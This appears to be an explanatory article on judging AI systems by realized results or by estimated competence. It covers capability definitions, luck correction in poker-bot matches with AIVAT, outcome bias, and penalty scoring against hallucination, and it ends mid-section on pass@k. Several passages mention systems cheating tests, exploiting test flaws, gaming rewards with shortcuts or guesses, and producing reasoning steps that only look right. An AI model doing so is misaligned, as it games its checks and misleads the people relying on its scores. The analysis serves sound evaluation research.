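# Crediting AI Systems for Results or for Estimated Competence

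## Results, competence and luck: the ideas the cases rely on

People who build, test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to judge how good those systems are. They can often judge an ordinary computer program by reading its code. A training process sets a machine-learning model's millions or billions of internal numbers from examples, but it doesn't produce a list of what the model can do, so testers give the model tasks and observe the results.

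A trial of an AI system gives people two things to judge it by. The **realized result** is what the system achieved on a given occasion, such as a solved problem or a mile driven without a crash. **Competence** is the ability that would produce good results across many occasions. People can observe results directly, but they have to estimate competence from those results and from whatever else they know about how the results came about. **Reliability** is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same task, and a **track record** is one system's accumulated results over time.

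Whether to go by results or by estimated competence matters in evaluating, training and deploying AI systems. In evaluations, testers give a system a score. In training, developers attach a number, the reward, to a model's attempts, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more common. In deployment, a company or a public authority decides whether to put a system into use with real users, with patients or on roads. The choice usually makes little difference, since able systems tend to succeed. It makes a large difference when a system succeeds by luck or by cheating, and when a system has an ability that the test failed to bring out.

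A driving test shows how competence and luck both affect results. One learner changes lanes without looking over the shoulder, and the lane happens to be empty. The result is as good as if the learner had looked, but the examiner marks a fault because the next lane may have a car in it. Another learner has memorized the test route and would be lost two streets away. A third usually drives well but is nervous and stalls twice at a junction. An examiner who went by results alone would pass the first two and fail the third. A driving examiner can see where the learner looks, but testers of AI systems often have no comparable view of how a system produces its results.

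### What it means to have an ability

Cognitive scientists standardly distinguish what a creature knows from what it does, a distinction they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is how the system uses that knowledge when someone prompts it to show what it knows. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has performed badly but still knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

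The distinction is useful when a fairer test changes the verdict. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because the failure persisted after the obstacle was removed, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that the competence is missing.

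*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin turn it into a definition testers could use. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tries". They develop the definition using the example of an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

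If Kevin correctly identifies a single vase as a forgery, he may have guessed, so the tester needs many vases. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every word at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer that a good language model gives, but almost nobody would say that it therefore has the good model's abilities.

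Suppose Kevin really can spot forgeries but fails because the light is bad or he is distracted. He still has the ability. Language models are also very sensitive to conditions. Their scores rise when the prompt includes a few worked examples or has the model write out its reasoning first. Harding and Sharadin describe such changes as better ways of bringing out an ability the model already had.

Even many successes in good light would not show that Kevin can recognize forgeries. He may have seen all of these vases before and memorized the labels, or he may be sorting them by wear, and the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, if a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model can give the right answer without adding. Real cases are much the same. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that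 scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Much of that success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and BERT did worse on examples that researchers had built to defeat the shortcuts. GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

The full definition covers all three problems. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling its output, and so on), its outputs reliably succeed across many questions when the best explanation of them is that they were directed at the task. "Trying" here means only that the output is best explained this way, not that the model has a will. To find out whether an output was an attempt, the tester varies the input. The output should change if, and only if, the variation matters to the task. If the model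 is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer from 57 to 58, and rewording "what is" as "what is the sum of" should make no difference. The model instructed to output 57 fails this test because it still answers 57 when the number changes. The tester discards the outputs that were not attempts and measures success on the rest.

This definition distinguishes refusal from failure. A model that declines to write a fraudulent email has not shown that it would write a bad one. The definition also makes an ability easier to establish than to rule out. One set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds is enough to establish the ability, but denying it means ruling out every set of conditions, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. Evidence of inability is therefore always weaker than it looks, and it is weaker still when the testers made little effort to draw the ability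 out.

Harding and Sharadin concede that varying the input will not always work. It cannot separate two abilities that lead to identical behavior, and for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input matters. If a model attempts only a narrow range of the questions, they advise caution about any claim about its ability. The reliability required also depends on the task, since even one situation in which a model produces something like hate speech may be cause for concern.

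They also allow for abilities that exist only in a particular setting. An auctioneer whose stock consists entirely of vases Kevin has memorized can sensibly employ him, although he would be useless at the auction house next door. So asking whether a system is competent requires specifying the task and the setting. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, take abilities to be dispositions to succeed, and they want an evaluation to predict performance on particular tasks as well as support comparisons at the level of abilities. Prediction is the practical reason for caring about competence, because whoever deploys a system has to live with its future results.

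### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a system has taken one test, and the tester wants to know what it would score on average over a great many tests of the same kind. The simplest model is

observed score = competence + luck

where competence is that long-run average and luck is whatever pushed this particular score above or below it. Luck in this sense includes which questions came up, the randomness with which language models choose their words, and slips by the grader. By construction it averages out to zero. In some games an analyst can calculate part of the luck and subtract it from the score. Elsewhere there are two remedies: test more, or correct the estimate.

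The correction goes by the name of shrinkage. In any group of test-takers the scores spread out partly because competence differs and partly because luck does. The share of the spread (strictly, of the variance) that comes from competence is the reliability of the test. The estimate is then

estimated competence = group mean + reliability of the test × (score − group mean)

"Reliability" here is a property of a test, and it depends on the test's length and on who takes it. In the ordinary sense, a system that solves a given task half the time is 50% reliable at that task, whatever test it takes. If luck plays no part in the scores, the test's reliability is 1 and the best estimate of each test-taker's competence is their own score. If all the test-takers are equally good, the reliability is 0 and the best estimate for each of them is the group mean.

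That second case is less artificial than it sounds. If thirty AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) each attempt twenty tasks, with a 50% chance of success on every one, they are equally competent and each should solve ten on average. The chance that any one agent solves fifteen or more is about 2%, but the chance that at least one of the thirty does so is about 47%. The top scorer solves 14.5 tasks on average, a success rate of over 72%. That agent looks far better than those in the middle of the leaderboard, but on another twenty tasks it would solve ten on average, like everyone else. The shrinkage formula gives that answer from the first set of scores: 10 + 0 × (14.5 − 10) = 10.

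Usually the agents do differ somewhat. Suppose their true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10 percentage points. On twenty tasks, competence then contributes a variance of 4 and luck a variance of 4.8, so the test's reliability is 4/8.8, or about 0.45. An agent that solved fifteen gets an estimate of 10 + 0.45 × 5, a little over twelve. With two hundred tasks each, the reliability rises to about 0.89, and the correction is much smaller: an agent that solves 75% of them gets an estimate of about 72%.

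The formula relies on several assumptions. Someone has to choose the comparison group, and an agent's estimated competence shrinks toward a different mean if it is grouped with agents from a strong laboratory than if it is grouped with amateur entries. The formula also ignores differences in task difficulty, which richer models estimate. Its most serious gap is that it does not account for memorizing or cheating, which do not average out as luck does. An agent that has found a flaw in the test will exploit it again, so its score will be repeatable and the test will appear highly reliable. More testing of the same kind reduces the effect of luck but not of memorizing or cheating, so the tester has to look at something other than the score to detect them.

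### What a reward should depend on

Economists arrived at the same equation by studying pay. An employer (the "principal") sees how a job turned out but cannot see how hard the worker (the "agent", here a person) tried. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) writes the outcome as x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is random factors outside the worker's control. Effort is a burden, so a flat wage gives the worker no reason to work hard. Pay that depends on the outcome gives a reason but also exposes the worker to luck, and people dislike risk and want compensation for it. The best contract balances incentive against risk. It pays a bonus when the outcome is more likely under high effort than under low effort and imposes a penalty when it is less likely, with bigger adjustments for stronger evidence.

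This line of work became famous for an older result, now known as the informativeness principle. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström asked when a second signal, y, would let both sides do better than a contract based on the outcome x alone. He found that y has value if and only if it carries information about the worker's action, a, beyond what x already carries. Equivalently, y has no value exactly when the joint probability of x and y can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a). The action then appears only in the factor without y, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about a from y.

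One of his examples is a machine repairman whose pay depends on how long the machine runs. The machine can also break down because of a part he does not control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the better contract pays him more for the same running time when that part was outside his control. Similarly, farm workers should not bear the loss of a crop to a natural disaster, beyond their ordinary share of the risk. The principle can also show that a signal should be ignored. Suppose a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not the amount of damage. The amount then adds no evidence of carelessness beyond the accident itself, so an insurer who can bear the risk should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest, however large.

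Holmström's signal can be very noisy and still be useful. Even the most casual supervision has some value if it costs nothing to obtain and write into the contract. Real monitoring does cost something, but he notes that an employer can save money by checking only occasionally or only after bad outcomes. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says that the principle is widely believed to be the most robust result in its field, and that researchers have used it to test whether chief executives' pay is efficient. Holmström himself cautions that although comparing an executive with rivals can filter out luck, fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions.

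The argument about risk does not carry over to AI in any obvious way. A model in training draws no salary and needs no compensation for bad luck, and a developer who can run millions of attempts can average out a good deal of ordinary noise, which an employer with one repairman cannot do. The statistical argument does carry over. If two attempts end in the same result but other evidence distinguishes the one that came from competence, rewarding both equally throws away information. Averaging cannot remove flaws in the test, so that information may be the only way to correct for them.

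Training can use an **outcome reward**, which depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, or a **process reward**, which depends on the steps taken, whatever the result. The program, person or model that decides whether a result or step counts as correct is usually called the verifier. For an arithmetic problem, an outcome verifier compares the last line with the known answer, while a process verifier checks the working line by line. Outcome rewards are easy to assign and hard to dispute where the answer is known, but they give full credit for a lucky guess or a shortcut. Process rewards can distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky one, and by the informativeness principle that extra information should be useful. However, they take more work to assign and depend on how well the verifier judges the steps. In Holmström's model, the extra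 signal helps because it is evidence of what the worker did. If training teaches a model to produce steps that look right whether or not they reflect how it reached its answer, the steps no longer provide that evidence, and the case for rewarding them no longer holds.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In practice, people let outcomes affect their judgments of decisions, even in cases that researchers have designed so that the outcome should not matter. The classic evidence comes from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In its first experiment, twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients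 die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over seven such pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Every student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which if anything reduced the gap.

The students had all the information that the physician had, including the odds, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the choice from the death. Of the eight whom the experimenters asked afterwards, seven said that outcomes should not count, but those seven also showed the bias.

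Later experiments in the paper come closer to the decisions that people make about AI systems. In one, subjects rated the future competence of a physician who only gave advice and never operated, on a scale where 100 stood for the most competent physician in the United States. Good outcomes raised the rating by a small amount, 3.4 points on average, even though Baron and Hershey counted only the subjects who said that outcomes were irrelevant to it. An experiment on delegation had a more striking result. The 111 subjects imagined another student drawing cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each for a red card. The student could draw from an ordinary deck, half red, or from a mystery deck whose mix of colors was unknown, and always switched decks after the first draw. Because a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it and a black card is a reason to leave, students who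 began with that deck made a better choice if they switched after losing than if they switched after winning. But the subjects tended to favor the students who won. After two wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student decide for them and 1 became less willing; after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death, a wider gap than the original study found for this case. Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 clearly said otherwise, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. For the majority, "bias" may be the wrong word, or at least an incomplete one, because they were applying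 a standard they openly held.

This standard is often sensible. Baron and Hershey note that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, and that it may be the best evidence available when the judge has nothing else to use. People can also use such evidence well. In Mercier (2026), participants accurately predicted how another person would do at arithmetic, and their inferences about ability were close to those of a rational statistical model. But participants in the 1988 experiments gave the outcome too much weight, letting it change their ratings even though it added no information about the decision. Likewise, if a tester has already read a model's working and found it unsound, a correct final answer adds no information about the quality of that working.

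### Two ways to go wrong

People who judge AI systems often make two errors. One is to credit a success that competence did not produce. For example, the agent at the top of a leaderboard may have been lucky, seen the questions before, or found a way to pass the test without doing the work. In an evaluation, this error produces a wrong number, which somebody can correct later. The error is worse in training, because the reward makes whatever behavior earned it more common.

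The other error is to credit or deny competence that nobody has seen. Testers make this error when they take failure under one prompt as proof of inability, or when they assume, without checking, that a better prompt or a few more attempts would have brought success. A second test on another day would help with the nervous learner who stalled at the junction, but finding the right second test for an AI system may take a good deal of work.

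## Poker: removing luck from a win record

Poker programs have played professionals in several public matches, and the final chip counts depended on the cards as well as the play. The usual game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each receive two private cards and share up to five face-up cards. At each stage, a player can fold (give up the pot), match the other's bet, or raise by any amount up to a fixed limit. Each hand opens with a forced bet called the big blind, and players measure win rates in big blinds per hundred hands. Professionals consider a win rate of 5 sizable.

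In spring 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold 'em against four of the world's best specialists at a casino in Pittsburgh. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per hundred hands, according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) by Ganzfried, one of Claudico's creators. But the university announced a "statistical tie" in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015). The Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015) describes Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, insisting on a draw as the last hands were dealt, while Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, smiled and shook his head.

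Ganzfried reports that the margin was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level, which means equally good players would produce a gap that large by luck between 5% and 10% of the time. Calling this a draw was hard to justify. The data were barely consistent with a margin of zero and just as consistent with one of about 18, and the best single estimate still put the humans well ahead.

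Single hands sometimes showed more about Claudico's play than its overall result did. In one, Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in more than half its chips. To be profitable, a call had to win about 25% of the time, and it would have won about 33% against the pair of nines its opponent held. Ganzfried traced the fold to how the program rounded its opponent's bets, which made it act as if the pot were much smaller than it was. An expert could see that flaw from one hand, regardless of the next card.

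The next two programs won clearly. In late 2016 DeepStack, built mainly at the University of Alberta, played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 49.2 big blinds per hundred hands (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). In January 2017 Libratus, also from Carnegie Mellon, played 120,000 hands against four top specialists over 20 days. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) gives the margin as 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, significant at the 99.98% level.

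Even after luck is removed, a win rate depends on the strength of the opponents, so DeepStack's larger margin does not mean it is the better program. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), by the rival team that built Libratus, describes DeepStack's opponents as "non-elite" and adds that DeepStack never defeated the earlier top programs.

### Why so many hands settle so little

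Luck affects the result of a single poker hand far more than any realistic difference in skill. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a program play a million hands against itself and found that the result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. Professionals call an edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand sizable. Averaging over n hands divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so an edge of that size reaches twice its standard error only when n is about (2 × 13 / 0.05)², or 270,000 hands, far more than the 20,000 that each of Claudico's opponents played in two weeks.

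The organizers of that match had already tried to reduce luck by dealing every hand twice. One professional played a deal against Claudico while a partner in another room played it with the cards swapped. In Ganzfried's example, a human with two aces wins $5,000 from the program's two kings, and the program wins $10,000 when it holds the aces in the same situation. The program did better over the two hands because it won more with the aces and lost less with the kings, although the first hand alone would make the human seem the better player.

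Duplicate dealing still leaves a lot of luck in the results. Strong players choose partly at random, because anyone who bets only with good cards soon becomes predictable. A rare bluff may then happen to come when the opponent has an excellent hand.

### How AIVAT works

Burch and colleagues designed AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) to calculate much of this luck and remove it. AIVAT provides part of the luck term in the equation that splits an observed score into competence and luck.

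The evaluator first needs an estimate of how many chips each situation is worth to the player. Burch and colleagues took theirs from a program playing against itself. The evaluator then goes back through a finished hand and adds a correction at every chance event:

correction = E[u(a)] − u(o)

Here u is the value estimate, o is what happened, and E[u(a)] is the average of the estimate over everything that could have happened, weighted by probability.

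Suppose two players have each staked 50 chips, no more betting is possible, and one shared card is still to come. One player will win with 80% of the remaining cards, so that player's expected gain is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 chips. If a bad card comes, the player loses 50. The correction is the value before the card minus the value after it, 30 − (−50) = 80, so the evaluator records −50 + 80 = +30. If a good card comes, the player wins 50, the correction is 30 − 50 = −20, and the record is again +30. Across many such hands, the corrections average 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 80 = 0.

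The value estimate in that example was exact. If the evaluator instead wrongly values the good cards at +20 and the bad ones at −30, the average estimate is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10, so the corrections are −10 and +40. The evaluator then records +40 after a good card and −10 after a bad one. The record is no longer a constant +30, but its average is still 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30. The corrections average to zero whatever values the evaluator chooses, because each is an expected value minus one random draw with that same expected value. A poor estimate therefore makes the record less precise but does not bias it. Even an estimate that values the bad cards above the good ones, which makes the record noisier than the raw chips, leaves the long-run average correct. Developers use a similar subtraction when they train systems with average-reward baselines.

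AIVAT corrects for luck in a player's own random choices in the same way, if the evaluator knows the probabilities behind them. For example, a program's strategy in some situation might be to bet 30% of the time and check (decline to bet) 70% of the time. If it bets when betting is the less valuable choice, AIVAT adds back the difference between the average value of the two options, weighted 30 to 70, and the value of the bet. Bad play still lowers the program's score because the comparison is with the program's own average, and bluffing too often lowers that average.

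Knowing the program's strategy also lets the evaluator average the result over all the hands with which the program might have bet as it did, giving more weight to the more likely ones. This is valid because the opponent could not see the program's private cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

Because AIVAT is provably unbiased, a player cannot raise their expected score by adapting to it. Few scores that people use to judge AI systems have this guarantee. The organizers of the DeepStack match relied on it when they gave cash prizes to the three professionals with the highest AIVAT scores, so the prizes rewarded estimated skill, even if other players had won more chips.

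The guarantee assumes that the evaluator fixes the value estimate before seeing the hands. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately violated this assumption using 10,000 published hands. With one set of values fitted to the data, all fourteen players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other sets, they could make any player they chose appear to have won or lost. They know of no published evaluation that has made this mistake.

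### What the correction is worth

In the test by Burch and colleagues, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a hand's result by 68%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many were needed. With DeepStack's own value estimates, the reduction was 85%, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of more than forty. This correction changed DeepStack's margin only from 49.2 to 48.6, but moved it from a little over four standard errors from zero to more than twenty. Eleven professionals completed the 3,000 hands asked of them, and the corrected results were enough to show that DeepStack was better than ten of them.

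*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After correction with AIVAT, this loss became a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. The two figures are compatible, because the raw loss was smaller than its standard error and so was almost no evidence either way. The corrected gain is stronger evidence, but at just under two standard errors it is not overwhelming.

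The calculation depends heavily on access to the player's strategy. Kim and Sandholm tried to repeat it without Pluribus's betting probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. An older way of estimating values reduced the standard error from 8.8 to 8.5, and their own method reduced it to 7.5.

### Language models at the table

AIVAT requires known probabilities for the chance events, which a shuffled deck supplies. To help much, it also needs a recorded strategy for at least one player. A language model chooses moves by generating text and has no such record, so a tester would have to run it many times on the same hand to learn how often it would fold. However, AIVAT can use the opponent's strategy instead if that is known.

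Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) used this in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. Each language model played 5,000 hands against their company's poker program. The program plays a nearly unbeatable strategy, and they could look up its betting probabilities. All figures below are in big blinds per hundred hands.

| Player | Chips won or lost | After AIVAT | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (Extra High reasoning) | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
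| GPT-5.4 (Extra High reasoning) | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 (High reasoning) | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Folding every hand | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 won chips against a program far stronger than themselves. GPT-5.4's gain falls from 29.1 to 5.5 once the evaluator averages over all the hands the program could have held. Luck in the cards accounts for another 9.6 and luck in the program's choices for 13.8, which leaves −17.8. GPT-5.4 was also about 55 big blinds ahead of GPT-5.3 by chip count, but their corrected scores don't show which is better. Grok 4 did about as well as a player who folds every hand.

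Provost and colleagues estimate that correcting for luck reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. *PokerSkill* (2026), which used the same service to score language models, puts the factor at about thirty, so 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as 150,000 uncorrected ones.

These scores do not penalize predictable play, because the company's program does not adapt to its opponent. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop (the first three shared cards) only with its very best hands, which a clever opponent would soon work out. Provost and colleagues think the language models are probably much easier to beat than their scores suggest.

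When language models play only each other, nobody's strategy is on record, and organizers either play more hands or deal in duplicate. *Poker Arena* (2026) played more hands, with seven models and 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. It left luck in the scores and estimated its size by resampling the sessions. Claude won 15,730 chips, with a 95% interval from 6,720 to 26,351, and was the only model whose result was clearly above zero. Kimi's result was clearly below zero, and four models in the middle were too close to rank. HoldemAgentBench's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) uses duplicate dealing and reports a raw win rate alongside a "skill" rate from hands replayed at every position. Softmax runs an environment that deals each shuffled deck twice, with the seats rotated. Duplicate dealing suits language models well because the same model can play both sides of a deal with no memory of the first, so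 it doesn't need a partner in another room to play the other side.

Reports on other contests encourage readers to infer skill from small samples. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* compares models that each held two aces, with results ranging from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467, and attributes the spread to their decisions. But the models played these hands in different games, so the community cards and the opponents' hands could explain much of the spread. The page does note that large early leads often didn't last.

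### Trading with real money

Trading contests such as Alpha Arena, in which language models trade with real money, lack both things that AIVAT needs: known probabilities for chance events and a record of the players' strategies. An analyst can calculate the chance that the next card is a heart, but not how likely a price was to fall on a day when it rose, so there is no average to subtract. Comparing each account with one that simply held the same assets removes the movement of the market as a whole, but not the luck of individual bets.

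Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, distinguish a raw outcome from a risk-adjusted one, which accounts for the risks taken to get it. The adjustment matters in a contest because a model that borrows heavily to bet on one asset is likely to finish near the top or the bottom regardless of its judgment. But the adjustment does not make a short record informative. Suppose an excellent trader's average yearly profit over the market equals the standard deviation of that profit. After two weeks, the expected profit is 1/26 of the yearly figure, but the standard deviation is 1/√26 of its yearly figure, or about five times the expected profit. The trader would be behind the market about 42% of the time, and the expected profit would take four years to reach two standard errors.

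## Question tests: credit for a guess and for the best of many attempts

The evaluators of poker programs could remove much of the luck from a score because they knew the probabilities behind it. In a test of questions with known answers, luck affects the score mainly when a model guesses, and the tester usually cannot tell which right answers were guesses.

Most question tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rule encourages hallucination, in which a model confidently states a plausible falsehood. Because a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know", a model that always guesses will tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks)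 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

To illustrate how readily models guess, they also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A tester who asked only once and happened to get the right date would have credited the model with knowledge it did not have.

### Penalties for wrong answers

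The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the prompt, and score each reply like this:

- right answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1−t)

If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of an answer is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t). That is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

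Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test. For the remaining 40, one outputs "I don't know" each time, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Threshold t | Penalty per wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
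| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

The models tie at t = 0.1 because one in ten guesses is right. At any higher threshold, the model that abstains when it doesn't know the answer scores higher.

Guessing adds about four points per hundred questions of this kind, however long the test is, so the tester has to change the scoring rule to remove the gain.

Some human exams have long used such a rule. If a question has N options and a wrong answer loses 1/(N−1) points, a blind guess scores zero on average. This penalty is equivalent to setting t = 1/N. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, includes this rule in one of its prompts for language models. The rule removes the gain from blind guessing but not from partly informed guessing. With four options, a model that can rule out two is right half the time, so it gains an average of 0.5 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/3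 of a point by answering. That may be fair credit for partial knowledge, but anyone who relies on such answers will be misled half the time.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, so answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies across uses and groups of users. They settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but stated openly. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily scores better under a mild penalty and a cautious one scores better under a harsh penalty, so no model is best under both unless it is always right. A single model that is given the threshold can adjust how readily it answers.

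They also want these penalties in the main benchmarks on which developers compete. Separate tests for hallucination already exist, but developers have little reason to train models to be cautious on those tests if caution lowers their scores everywhere else.

### A current benchmark that subtracts points

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. It gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which is the rule above with t = 0.5. In the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, though, at 68%.

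Fable's two figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it did not get right, which works out at about 59% right, 5% wrong and 36% declined or partly answered. If each error in these same replies deducted three points instead of one, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2, although both might decline more often if they were told about the higher penalty.

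Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, defend the net score as a guide to how useful a model will be in practice. But usefulness depends on the user. Fable gets more answers right, so it may suit someone who can easily check each one, but Gemini is better for someone who will act on the answers unchecked.

### An objection: models may not follow the rule

A score with penalties depends on which questions a model can answer correctly, whether it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and whether it applies the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these factors by testing twelve versions of four small open models on short factual questions. All twelve scored below zero at t = 0.75, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

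Moon then added a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". At t = 0.75, this raised the average rate of abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Without the line, some models were inconsistent on as many as 40% of the questions, for example by declining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still largely ignored the threshold.

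A model can therefore look cautious because of how the prompt describes the permitted replies, even if it can't usefully predict which questions it will get wrong. Moon's main results are for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried stated thresholds on four frontier models. Moon reports that all four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but that at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

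A program needs no knowledge to decline every question, so a scoring rule that ranks such a program above four frontier models measures something besides knowledge. Testers can avoid this confusion by publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can calculate the score at any threshold.

Training rewards create the same incentive to guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that an outcome reward often makes a model's confidence less accurate and leads to more wrong answers in other subjects. They have the model state a confidence q along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that number (the Brier score).

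If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, a model that claims to be certain has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while one that reports 10% confidence has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. Under this rule, the model always does best by reporting its honest confidence. Its expected reward is then p², where p is the chance that the answer is right, so it still gains by being right more often. The model estimates its own competence, and its results over many questions determine whether that estimate increases its reward.

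### The best of many attempts, or all of them

Because of the randomness in its choice of words, a language model can fail a question once and answer it correctly on the next try. The usual measure of what it can do with several tries is **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, a tester runs n attempts (at least k), counts the c successes, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

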